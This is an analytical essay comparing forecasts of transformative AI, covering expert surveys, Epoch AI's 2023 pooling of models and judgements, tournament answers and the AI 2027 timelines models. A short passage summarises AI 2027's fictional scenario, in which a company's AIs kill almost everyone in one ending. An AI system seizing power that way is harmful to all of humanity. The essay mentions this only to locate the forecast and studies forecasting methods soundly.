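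That question may itself be the best explanation. Before dating full automation, the occupations group had to date the automation of four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of one of the hardest jobs to automate. They would then have read "all occupations" as including that hardest job. The tasks group did no such exercise. A future survey could test this explanation by giving both groups the same exercise first. Some respondents may also have had slow adoption in mind despite the instructions, and the data can't rule that out.

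Articles report the earlier date, for tasks, more often than the later one, for occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only the tasks figure, and one gave both.

The survey's long-range answers are also less stable than its short-range ones. Between 2022 and 2023 the tasks median moved 13 years earlier and the occupations median 48 years earlier, while the dates for 32 narrower milestones moved earlier by an average of one year. This is partly because the curves in the previous section are flat, so a small change in probability can move a distant median a long way. The answers are sometimes inconsistent too. In 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, which is three years after they expected it to outperform humans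 at every task.

### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts regular rounds of questions to the same people, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and to a separate group from the general public. Repeated questions show how much individuals change their minds, whereas each wave of the researcher survey draws a new sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the white paper on the first rounds, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to uncertainty within each expert's answers and the rest to disagreement between experts.

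The medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters come from the eighth round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in April and May 2026. They are forecasts of when most of the panel will agree that the milestone has arrived, so they include the time it takes to convince doubters.

As the first section showed, removing the assumption that transformative AI arrives this century moves the experts' median from 2050 to about 2057. It moves the earlier part of the curve less. The year in which the forecast reaches 25% shifts from 2039 to about 2042.

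The same assumption would change the researcher survey's medians much more, because more of the survey's probability lies after 2100. Linear interpolation between the figures in Adamczewski's table puts the published tasks curve at about 75% by 2100 and the occupations curve at about 45%. If we keep only the futures in which the milestone arrives by then, the median for tasks moves from 2047 to 2040, and the median for occupations moves from 2110 to about 2056. The gap between them shrinks from 63 years to 16. Most of the apparent disagreement about the date was about whether full automation would happen this century at all. For the same reason, the panel's 2050 and the survey's 2116 are much closer than they look, though the panel's milestone is easier because it leaves out physical work.

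Another question from the same round is closer to transformative AI as defined here, because it is about impact. On its scale, Level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity, and Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would be at Level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would be at Level 10, or 35% together. Their answers on the other milestone, AI outperforming top professionals in every desk job, imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first comes from averages and the second from medians, but the experts may well think that AI can transform the world before it reaches that milestone.

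### Whose judgement deserves weight?

We can already score forecasts for 2025 and 2026, unlike those for 2050. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Todd, who is also a member of the panel, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected to happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

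| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard coding problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
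| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's first two forecasts were already more bullish than most.

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In the December 2024 wave of the researcher survey, which had more than 1,000 respondents, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, found by its AI, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. How surprised the respondents should be depends on the probability they gave to a solution this early, which can't be worked out from the median alone. If they thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. Todd had given it 7% by the end of 2027. One event with a 4% chance isn't enough to discredit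 a forecaster, but it is more damaging when the other misses are in the same direction.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecasts fairly accurate. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%) and for the hacking test Cybench (62% against 82%). Earlier, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* had checked the 2016 researcher survey against six years of progress and concluded that its forecasts were, overall, "just right".

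Forecasters' errors also depend on what they are forecasting. An older analysis from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other indicators, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment so far. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores have not necessarily predicted its arrival too late.

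How far this record should move a long-run forecast depends partly on whether the results on the five measures were independent. If someone starts evenly split between a school that expects fast progress and one that expects slow progress, and the fast school gave three times as much probability to what happened on each measure, five independent results would move the odds to 243 to 1 in the fast school's favour. The results probably weren't independent. Todd says his forecasts were too slow because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and that uncertainty affects every benchmark at once. If the five results amount to a single observation, the odds are only 3 to 1.

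In the two-worlds example from the previous section, odds of 3 to 1 raise the near world's weight from 50% to 75%, and the median falls from 5.3 years to 2.5. Odds of 243 to 1 lower the median only a little further, to 2.0. The two cases differ mainly in the tail, because the far world has a 25% chance at 3 to 1 and a 0.4% chance at 243 to 1.

Even 3 to 1 is too much if the two schools never disagreed about the short run. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AIs that do AI research will set off runaway progress. Both could have predicted the same benchmark scores for 2026, and in that case the scores are not evidence for either view of 2040.

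A good general forecasting record is also not enough to decide whose forecasts of transformative AI to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they were about as accurate as domain experts on near-term questions, so the results give no reason to prefer either group. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises the same problem for AI forecasters. They now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but no one yet knows how quickly their skill fades as questions become less ordinary.

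The recent record justifies giving superforecasters' AI timelines less weight than their reputation suggests, and giving more to people who expected the trend to continue. It is harder to decide how much weight to give company leaders, who see unreleased models before anyone else but also have products to sell. Todd observed that milestones they expected in six months took up to 18, but we can't tell from this whether to correct for their optimism over longer periods by adding up to a year or by multiplying by up to three. If a leader says a milestone is two years away, adding gives two to three years, while multiplying gives two to six.

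## Epoch AI's 2023 review: pooling models and pooling judgements

Survey respondents all answer much the same question, but a forecaster who also uses models must pool sources that differ in method and often in the milestone they forecast. In 2023 Epoch AI tried this with ten published forecasts, five from explicit models and five from people's judgement. All ten are now out of date, but Epoch published the forecasts, its staff's weights and its reason for each pooling rule, so we can check how much each choice mattered.

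| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights model | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
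| **Judgements** | | | | | |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| 2022 researcher survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |

The three models with the least weight extrapolate the intervals between past shifts to faster economic growth (phase transitions), the pace of major discoveries in AI research (the insights model), and progress in the technology for scanning and simulating a human brain. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests. Karnofsky and Cotra both worked at Open Philanthropy.

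Eight members of Epoch's staff set the weights. For each model, they estimated how likely it was that its assumptions and method were essentially accurate. For each judgement, they estimated how likely it was that the forecaster was well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Epoch scaled each person's numbers to add up to 1 and then averaged them. The staff disagreed widely about biological anchors, with weights from 0.14 to 0.83. (The eight weights actually average 0.52, not the published 0.50, and those for phase transitions average 0.14, not 0.16. This changes the pooled figure for 2050 by less than a point.)

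The published weights are scaled, so they don't show how much confidence a person has in the models overall. Someone who gives biological anchors a 50% chance of being roughly right and semi-informative priors 25% ends up with the same two-to-one ratio as someone who gives them 10% and 5%, even though the second person thinks both models are probably wrong.

Epoch also needed a probability for every date, but most sources gave probabilities for only a few. It fitted a gamma curve to each source's known points, as the researcher survey did with each respondent's answers, and used the curve to fill in the rest. The fitting could change a forecast considerably. Karnofsky had given transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted a curve to the last two figures and ignored the first, and that curve reaches 24% by 2030. Karnofsky probably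 didn't intend so high a probability that early, and Epoch warns that the curve is likely to miss important parts of Karnofsky's view. Samotsvety's own pooled figures, which Rose Hadshar lists in a comparison of timelines, were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Epoch's processing changed them to 28%, 60% and 89%.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report estimates when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, treating computing power as the main obstacle. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Cotra first estimates how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. Better algorithms then reduce that requirement every year, while cheaper chips and larger budgets increase the computation someone can buy. The probability for a given year is the chance that the biggest spender can afford the computation required that year.

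Nobody knows the requirement, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide in six ways. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, and the weights come from Shah's summary. The estimates are in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
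| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animals have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
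| None of these | | | 10% |

(*Grokking bioanchors* gives the short and long horizons the opposite weights, 15% and 20%.)

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while a research programme might run for years before giving any. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

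This rough calculation for 2040 combines the parts of the model. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years, reaching about $180 billion in 2040. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy about 256 times as much by 2040. If better algorithms also halve the compute required every 2.5 years, the 2040 run would be equivalent to about 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is more than enough for the lifetime and short-horizon medians, about enough for the genome median, and too little for the other three. Those three still contribute some probability by 2040 because each anchor has a wide distribution around its median.

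Biological anchors is therefore already a mixture whose weights depend on judgement. Its median of 2052 is the date when training transformative AI becomes affordable. The AI itself could arrive later if data or reliability is the obstacle, or earlier if someone finds a cheaper way to build it. Cotra guessed that these possibilities roughly cancel and rounded the median to 2050, with 2040 and 2080 as the earliest and latest plausible medians.

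### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson's model works from what someone should believe about when transformative AI will arrive if they know only when AI research began, how much effort has gone into it since, and that nobody has yet succeeded. Forecasters call this an outside view because it relies on broad base rates. Cotra's model takes an inside view because it relies on the details of how people build AI, nearly all of which Davidson leaves out.

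The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for the chance that something happens for the first time. After n failed trials, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. That implies a 50% chance on the very first trial, which is absurd for a field as hard as AI. The generalization replaces the 2 with 1/f, where f is the chance of success on the first trial:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(n + 1/f)

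chance of success within the next m trials = m/(m + n + 1/f − 1).

Suppose that each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, counts as one trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures.

| Chance of success in the first year | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% | 32% | 55% | 2085 |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 16% | 33% | 2183 |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 8% | 18% | 2383 |

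The last row is close to Davidson's 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, though Davidson's method was more elaborate. Davidson varied the start date and counted trials by researcher-years and by computing power, which makes the yearly chance rise as the field grows. Davidson also weighted several versions of the rule and updated the weights as failures accumulated.

### The two pooling rules

For the models, Epoch used the linear pool, another name for the mixture from the first section. With five sources, the chance of arrival by date t is

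P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + … + w₅P₅(t).

Epoch used this formula because each model starts from different assumptions. If exactly one set of assumptions is true, and each model's weight is the probability that its set is the true one, the formula gives the overall probability. In the pooled forecast, the probability that transformative AI arrives was 8% by 2030, 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089.

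For the judgements, Epoch used the geometric mean of odds. If O = P/(1 − P) is a source's odds, the rule is

O(t) = O₁(t)^w₁ × O₂(t)^w₂ × … × O₅(t)^w₅, and P(t) = O(t)/(1 + O(t)).

The judgements are all-things-considered forecasts, so Epoch thought it made more sense to combine them using what it called forecasting best practices. The pooled probability of transformative AI arriving was 25% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100, with a median of 2045.

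The geometric mean of odds gives extreme opinions more weight than an ordinary average (the linear pool) does. If two equally weighted sources give probabilities of 1% and 50%, the linear pool is 25.5%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, so the geometric mean is about 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9%.

### Does the choice of rule matter?

Epoch wrote that the pooled model forecast is sensitive to the weights and even more so to the pooling method. We can test this by applying both methods to the rounded figures in the first table.

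| | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | Epoch's published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, by 2030 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Models, by 2050 | 29% | 24% | 27% |
| Models, by 2100 | 51% | 51% | 54% |
| Judgements, by 2030 | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| Judgements, by 2050 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Judgements, by 2100 | 85% | 88% | 88% |

Changing the rule moves the models' figure for 2050 by five points and hardly affects the other two. The weights matter much more. The linear pool gives 41% by 2050 and 69% by 2100 with the weights of the staff member who liked biological anchors most, but 16% and 33% with the weights of the one who liked it least. At least for these dates, Epoch's statement seems to get the relative importance of the rule and the weights backwards. The choice of rule doesn't explain the 44 years between the two published medians either, since the linear pool would also have put the judgements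 at 57% by 2050.

The curve fitting mattered about as much as the pooling rule. Epoch's 8% by 2030 can't be a weighted average of the models' own figures, because only the highest of them is 8%. It must come from fitted curves that miss the points they were meant to pass through. Biological anchors probably causes most of the error, since it has half the weight and its figures don't suit a gamma curve. The simplest gamma curve has a constant yearly chance. If it starts in 2023 and reaches 47% by 2050, it gives 15% by 2030 and 84% by 2100, while the table has 8% and 78%. These errors affect the median too, because the pooled curve is so flat. Drawing straight lines between the rounded figures puts the median around 2098 under either rule, nine years later than Epoch's.

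Epoch's statement is more plausible for the far tail. A gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it gives no probability to "never". If the curve for biological anchors has reached 99.9% at some distant date while the other models are at 30%, the linear pool gives 65% and the geometric mean of odds gives 95%, because odds of 999 to 1 dominate the average. But Cotra gave a 10% chance that none of the anchors would work. If the curve levelled off at 90% instead, the two rules would give 60% and 66%. Much of the sensitivity to the pooling rule may therefore come from the curve's rise above 90%, which Cotra did not propose.

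### Arguments for and against each rule

Updating on new evidence before or after pooling gives the same result with the geometric mean of odds, but not with the linear pool. Suppose the two sources are again at 1% and 50%, and we observe something that is ten times as likely if AI will arrive by the date in question as if it won't. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% in either order. The linear pool gives 50% if we update first and 77% if we pool first.

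The conflict disappears if the weights change as well. The observation was about five times as likely under the 50% source as under the 1% source, so the 50% source's weight should rise from 50% to 83%, and the linear pool then gives 77% in either order. This works well for models, whose weights are supposed to be the probabilities of their assumptions. It also means that the 2023 weights need updating after three years of new data.

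The geometric mean of odds can also make a period the most likely one when no forecaster thought it was. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to arrival before 2040, 30% to the next twenty years and 10% to anything later, while another gives 10%, 30% and 60%. Both give the middle period 30%, and so does the linear pool. But if we apply the geometric rule to the cumulative probabilities, as Epoch did, we get 29% by 2040 and 71% by 2060. The middle period then has 42%, compared with 29% for each of the others.

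Both rules can give probabilities that are too moderate. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then sees an independent piece of evidence that takes them to 80%. Someone who saw both pieces would be at 94%, but both rules give 80%. If the two people saw the same evidence, 80% is correct. The right answer depends on how much their information overlaps, which neither rule takes into account.

Evidence from past forecasts supports pooling in general more than it supports either rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 resolved questions from the institute's 2022 tournament. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But the pooled forecasts didn't clearly beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, and the questions were short-range.

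David Roodman argued for a third method in a review of a draft of Cotra's report. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes his argument: the frameworks all measure the same thing, so we should multiply their distributions together and rescale the result, as we would with several uncertain measurements of one quantity. For example, take two bell curves centred on 2040 and 2080, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Averaging them gives two humps, with a 6% chance of arrival between 2055 and 2065. Multiplying them and rescaling gives one hump centred on 2060, with a 52% chance of arrival in those ten years.

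Commenters on that post objected that Cotra's anchors are competing hypotheses rather than repeated measurements. If training needs long-horizon feedback, the short-horizon estimate is wrong, and a compromise between the two estimates matches neither hypothesis. This objection seems right for the anchors. One commenter also pointed out that if AI could arrive by any of several routes, the forecaster should take the earliest date in each simulation. With two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working by 2050, this gives a 51% chance that AI arrives by then, while averaging gives 30%.

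This last point also applies to Epoch's five models. Whole brain emulation and biological anchors describe separate routes to transformative AI, and both could work. A late date for brain emulation is no reason to expect machine learning to take longer, but in the linear pool it still makes the combined forecast later. The effect is tiny only because brain emulation has a weight of 0.03.

### Why the two medians stayed separate

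Averaging the two pools equally would give 42% by 2050 and 71% by 2100, with a median in the mid-2060s, but Epoch published a separate median for each. It called the models roughly "prior-forming" and the judgements "posterior-forming". A prior is what someone believes before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is what they believe afterwards. This implies, though Epoch doesn't say so, that people who make all-things-considered forecasts have already looked at the models, so merging the pools would count the models twice.

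Suppose a model gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2040, or odds of 1 to 4. A forecaster starts from this figure and adds other evidence that triples the odds, to 3 to 4, or 43%. Averaging the forecaster's 43% with the model's 20% gives about 31%, which discards part of the added evidence, because the forecaster had already taken the model's figure into account. Averaging would be much easier to defend if the forecaster had never looked at the model or had misread it.

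The models and judgements in this review overlap. Cotra's personal forecast comes from the biological anchors model with updated inputs, so Cotra's work appears in both halves of the table. Karnofsky drew on several of the models, and Metaculus users could have read any of them. The judgements also overlap with one another, and separating them from the models does not solve that problem. Hadshar quotes one team of forecasters that thought it might be wise to defer somewhat to Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Metaculus.

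Epoch suggested that the judgements were so much earlier than the models because the forecasters may have rejected the models' methods, or accepted a method but preferred different inputs. Epoch thought most of the forecasters were relying on an inside view of recent progress. Samotsvety's forecast had moved considerably earlier since September 2022, largely because the team shifted from outside-view to inside-view models.

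### One group of forecasters, two very different answers

In another case, judgement was far more sceptical than the model. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. Some of its questions covered spending on AI training and progress in algorithms. Both are also inputs to the Direct Approach, a model that Epoch released in May 2023. Like biological anchors, the Direct Approach estimates the computation required, but it bases the estimate on how AI models improve with scale rather than on a comparison to the brain.

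*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts the tournament's answers into the model and keeps Epoch's values for the other inputs. The bottom two rows show the same groups' answers when asked directly in a follow-up survey.

| | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on training | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6–4.5x | 1.2–1.6x | 1.4–1.7x |
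| Model output: transformative AI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer: transformative AI by 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |
| Direct answer: artificial general intelligence by 2070 | | 13% | 25% |

The inputs matter a great deal. Over ten years, spending rises to 2.4 times its starting level if it grows 9% a year, and to 110 times if it grows 60% a year. But even with the superforecasters' slow growth, the model's probability of transformative AI by 2070 is above 50% and 14 times as high as their direct answer.

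Perhaps the forecasters didn't believe the model. The post describes this as very likely, and the forecasters' arguments support it. Several teams wrote that current methods might be a dead end, or that general intelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough. If the superforecasters' 3.75% were a mixture of the model and a view in which nothing arrives by 2070, the model's weight would be only 7%. For the experts, it would be 25%. These weights are upper limits, because the model's weight would be lower if the alternative view included any chance of arrival by 2070.

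The survey's respondents were also answering a different question. The survey defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world GDP is more than 15% above its previous record, while the model's milestone is AI that matches human performance on a transformative task. AI could reach that level decades before the economy grew that fast, or the economy might never grow that fast. The same respondents gave higher figures for general intelligence, which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. This narrows the gap, but 13% is still far below 53%.

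The estimate of required computation also came from Epoch. Putting the superforecasters' answers into the biological anchors model instead gives about 35% by 2070. So the choice of model accounts for some of the difference, though 35% is still nine times their direct answer.

The direct answers may be unreliable. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, and experts gave 16% and 10%. The chance by 2100 can't be lower, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Hadshar reports that during the tournament itself, superforecasters had put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of general intelligence at 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Linear interpolation gives about 43% by 2070 for superforecasters, and the same calculation gives about 62% for experts. These estimates are much closer to the model's 53% and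 65% than to the 13% and 25% that the groups gave in the follow-up survey.

So most of the apparent conflict between a model and its users may be between two sets of answers from the same tournament. The comparison isn't exact, because only about 30 superforecasters and 14 experts answered the Bostrom question, compared with 78 and 59 for the survey, and Bostrom might declare success before AI could replace all human labour. But the tournament rewarded accuracy and let people discuss their reasoning in teams, while the survey did neither. That is good reason to prefer the tournament answers when including these forecasters in a pool, and not to treat 3.75% as their considered view of when the technology arrives.

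### How the forecasts have aged

The main error in biological anchors was in its growth rates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. In 2020, effective computation had to grow roughly a trillion-fold to reach the required level. That takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate.

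Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where the easy improvements had already been made, and had acknowledged that this part of the model received the least research. The tournament's question about algorithms used the same image-recognition task. The actual rate, about 3x a year, is far above both groups' ranges in the table and well inside Epoch's. Pooling biological anchors with the tournament forecasts wouldn't have corrected the error, because both were based on progress on the same unrepresentative task.

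The much-criticised weights on the anchors turned out to matter less. When Scott Alexander changed them and several other inputs in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, although some of the changes pushed it in opposite directions. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn changed the weights and also assumed faster algorithmic progress and a lower requirement relative to the brain. The median was 2036 for his best guess and 2032 for a more aggressive version. Davidson's 2023 model, which adds AI-driven research to Cotra's framework, originally had a median of 2043. With Epoch's newer growth figures, the median is 2030.

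*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disagrees with this diagnosis and argues that Cotra was seriously wrong about the required computation, which was the hard part to estimate. Cotra could have made both errors, but an error in the requirement shifts the forecast less when growth is faster. If the requirement was a thousand times too high, it delays the forecast by more than five years at the expected growth rate and by about three at the actual one.

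Semi-informative priors has hardly changed, because it updates only on whether AI has arrived. In the version above with a 1 in 300 chance in the first year, six more years of failure lower the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The model counts 2020 to 2026 as six failures, regardless of what AI learned to do in that time. In versions that count trials by computing power, the yearly chance would have risen, because the field has been making far more trials each year. The model was meant as a starting point for people who know nothing else about AI, and giving it 28% of the weight in a pool treats it as much more than that.

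The judgements have held up better than the models, though they now look too late as well. The Metaculus median moved from 2039 in October 2022 to November 2030 by July 2026. Cotra has had to revise much shorter-range forecasts, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that predictions about software engineering made on 14 January felt much too conservative a month later. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The tournament's superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the domain experts had given 8.6%.

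Epoch also left out forecasts with less detailed explanations, including Kokotajlo's. Hobbhahn later wrote that Kokotajlo seemed to have had consistently better intuitions about timelines than anyone else Hobbhahn knew of. Requiring a detailed write-up favours people who write long reports, who aren't necessarily the most accurate forecasters.

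## AI 2027: a scenario set in the most likely year, with later medians

In 2023 Epoch left out Kokotajlo's forecast partly because it had no detailed explanation. On 3 April 2025 he and four co-authors published a very detailed one, *AI 2027*. It is a month-by-month story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, has a superhuman coder (SC) by March 2027 and, within about a year, an AI better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending OpenBrain races on and its AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other it slows down for a few months, and humanity survives.

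The probabilities are in a separate supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder (SC). Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch added their own estimates. The supplement has two models, and the forecasters then adjust the results by judgement. All the dates assume no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious disruption to supply chains.

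### The first model: extending a trend

METR timed people on a set of software tasks and checked which tasks AI models could do. A model's 80% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 15 minutes, and ask when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder (SC).

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
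|---|---|---|
| Horizon an SC needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | same |
| Chance that doublings keep the same length | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | same |
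| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | same |

(The ranges are 80% intervals.)

Lifland estimates that an SC must handle real projects of about six months. He raised the figure to 10 years for METR's tasks because they are tidier than real work, and because the people METR timed weren't always experts and didn't know the code they were working on.

A working year is 2,000 hours, so going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes 16.3 doublings. If each takes 4.5 months, the total is 73 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is

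4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / 0.1 = 37 months.

Jurkovic's requirement is about 80 times lower, so reaching it takes only ten doublings. Those take 45 months on the first curve and 29 on the second. The lower requirement therefore shortens the forecast by 28 months on the first curve but only 8 on the second.

The model then allows for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland's central estimate was that progress in algorithms was already 1.1 times faster than it would be without AI, and that an SC would make it 8.5 times faster. In the model, half of all progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power. In a rough calculation using Lifland's central values and the formula in the published code, the speedup shortens the wait to 39 months on the steady curve and 20 months on the accelerating one, so the SC arrives in July 2028 or December 2026.

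Those are median-parameter runs, one for each curve. The median of Lifland's simulations was August 2027, which falls between those two dates because the simulations mix the curves. For a given curve, a median-parameter run and the simulations give similar dates, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). The required horizon is extremely uncertain, but it affects the wait only through its logarithm, which removes most of the skew.

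### The second model: benchmarks and gaps

The second model starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR had tested people and AIs. The forecasters first estimate when AI will score 1.5, roughly what they think the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6, and a curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch used an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031, much wider than Jurkovic's, which ended in November 2026.

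An AI that does well on RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job, so the forecasters list what it would lack and estimate how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

| Gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
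| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation draws a length for each gap, adds them up, and shortens the total as AI speeds up research. If there is still no SC by about 2028, it also slows the growth of research staff and, from 2029, of computing power. Finally, it subtracts the time by which internal models lead public ones. The draws are correlated because if one gap is hard to close, the others probably are too.

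FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* endorses this method, but its forecasters got a date years later than the others did. The biggest disagreement is about working without clear feedback. FutureSearch's forecasters pointed out that real projects involve dozens of people with conflicting and changing priorities, which an AI would have to keep track of.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects that this kind of forecast has a bad record, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The "anything else" row allows for such gaps, but nobody has data to set its size, so Jurkovic's 3 months and FutureSearch's 14.7 months are both guesses.

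### From model medians to personal forecasts

The table gives each forecaster's median year for the SC, with 80% intervals where they published them.

| Forecaster | Trend model | Benchmarks and gaps | Personal forecast | Personal modal year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | | | 2028 | about 2027 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025–2033) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2028 (2026–2040) | about 2027 |
| Lifland | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | about 2027 |
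| FutureSearch | | 2032 (2026–after 2050) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) | about 2027 |

The medians differ by up to five years, but the modal years are about the same. The modes of Lifland's model outputs were 2026 for the trend model and 2027 for the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

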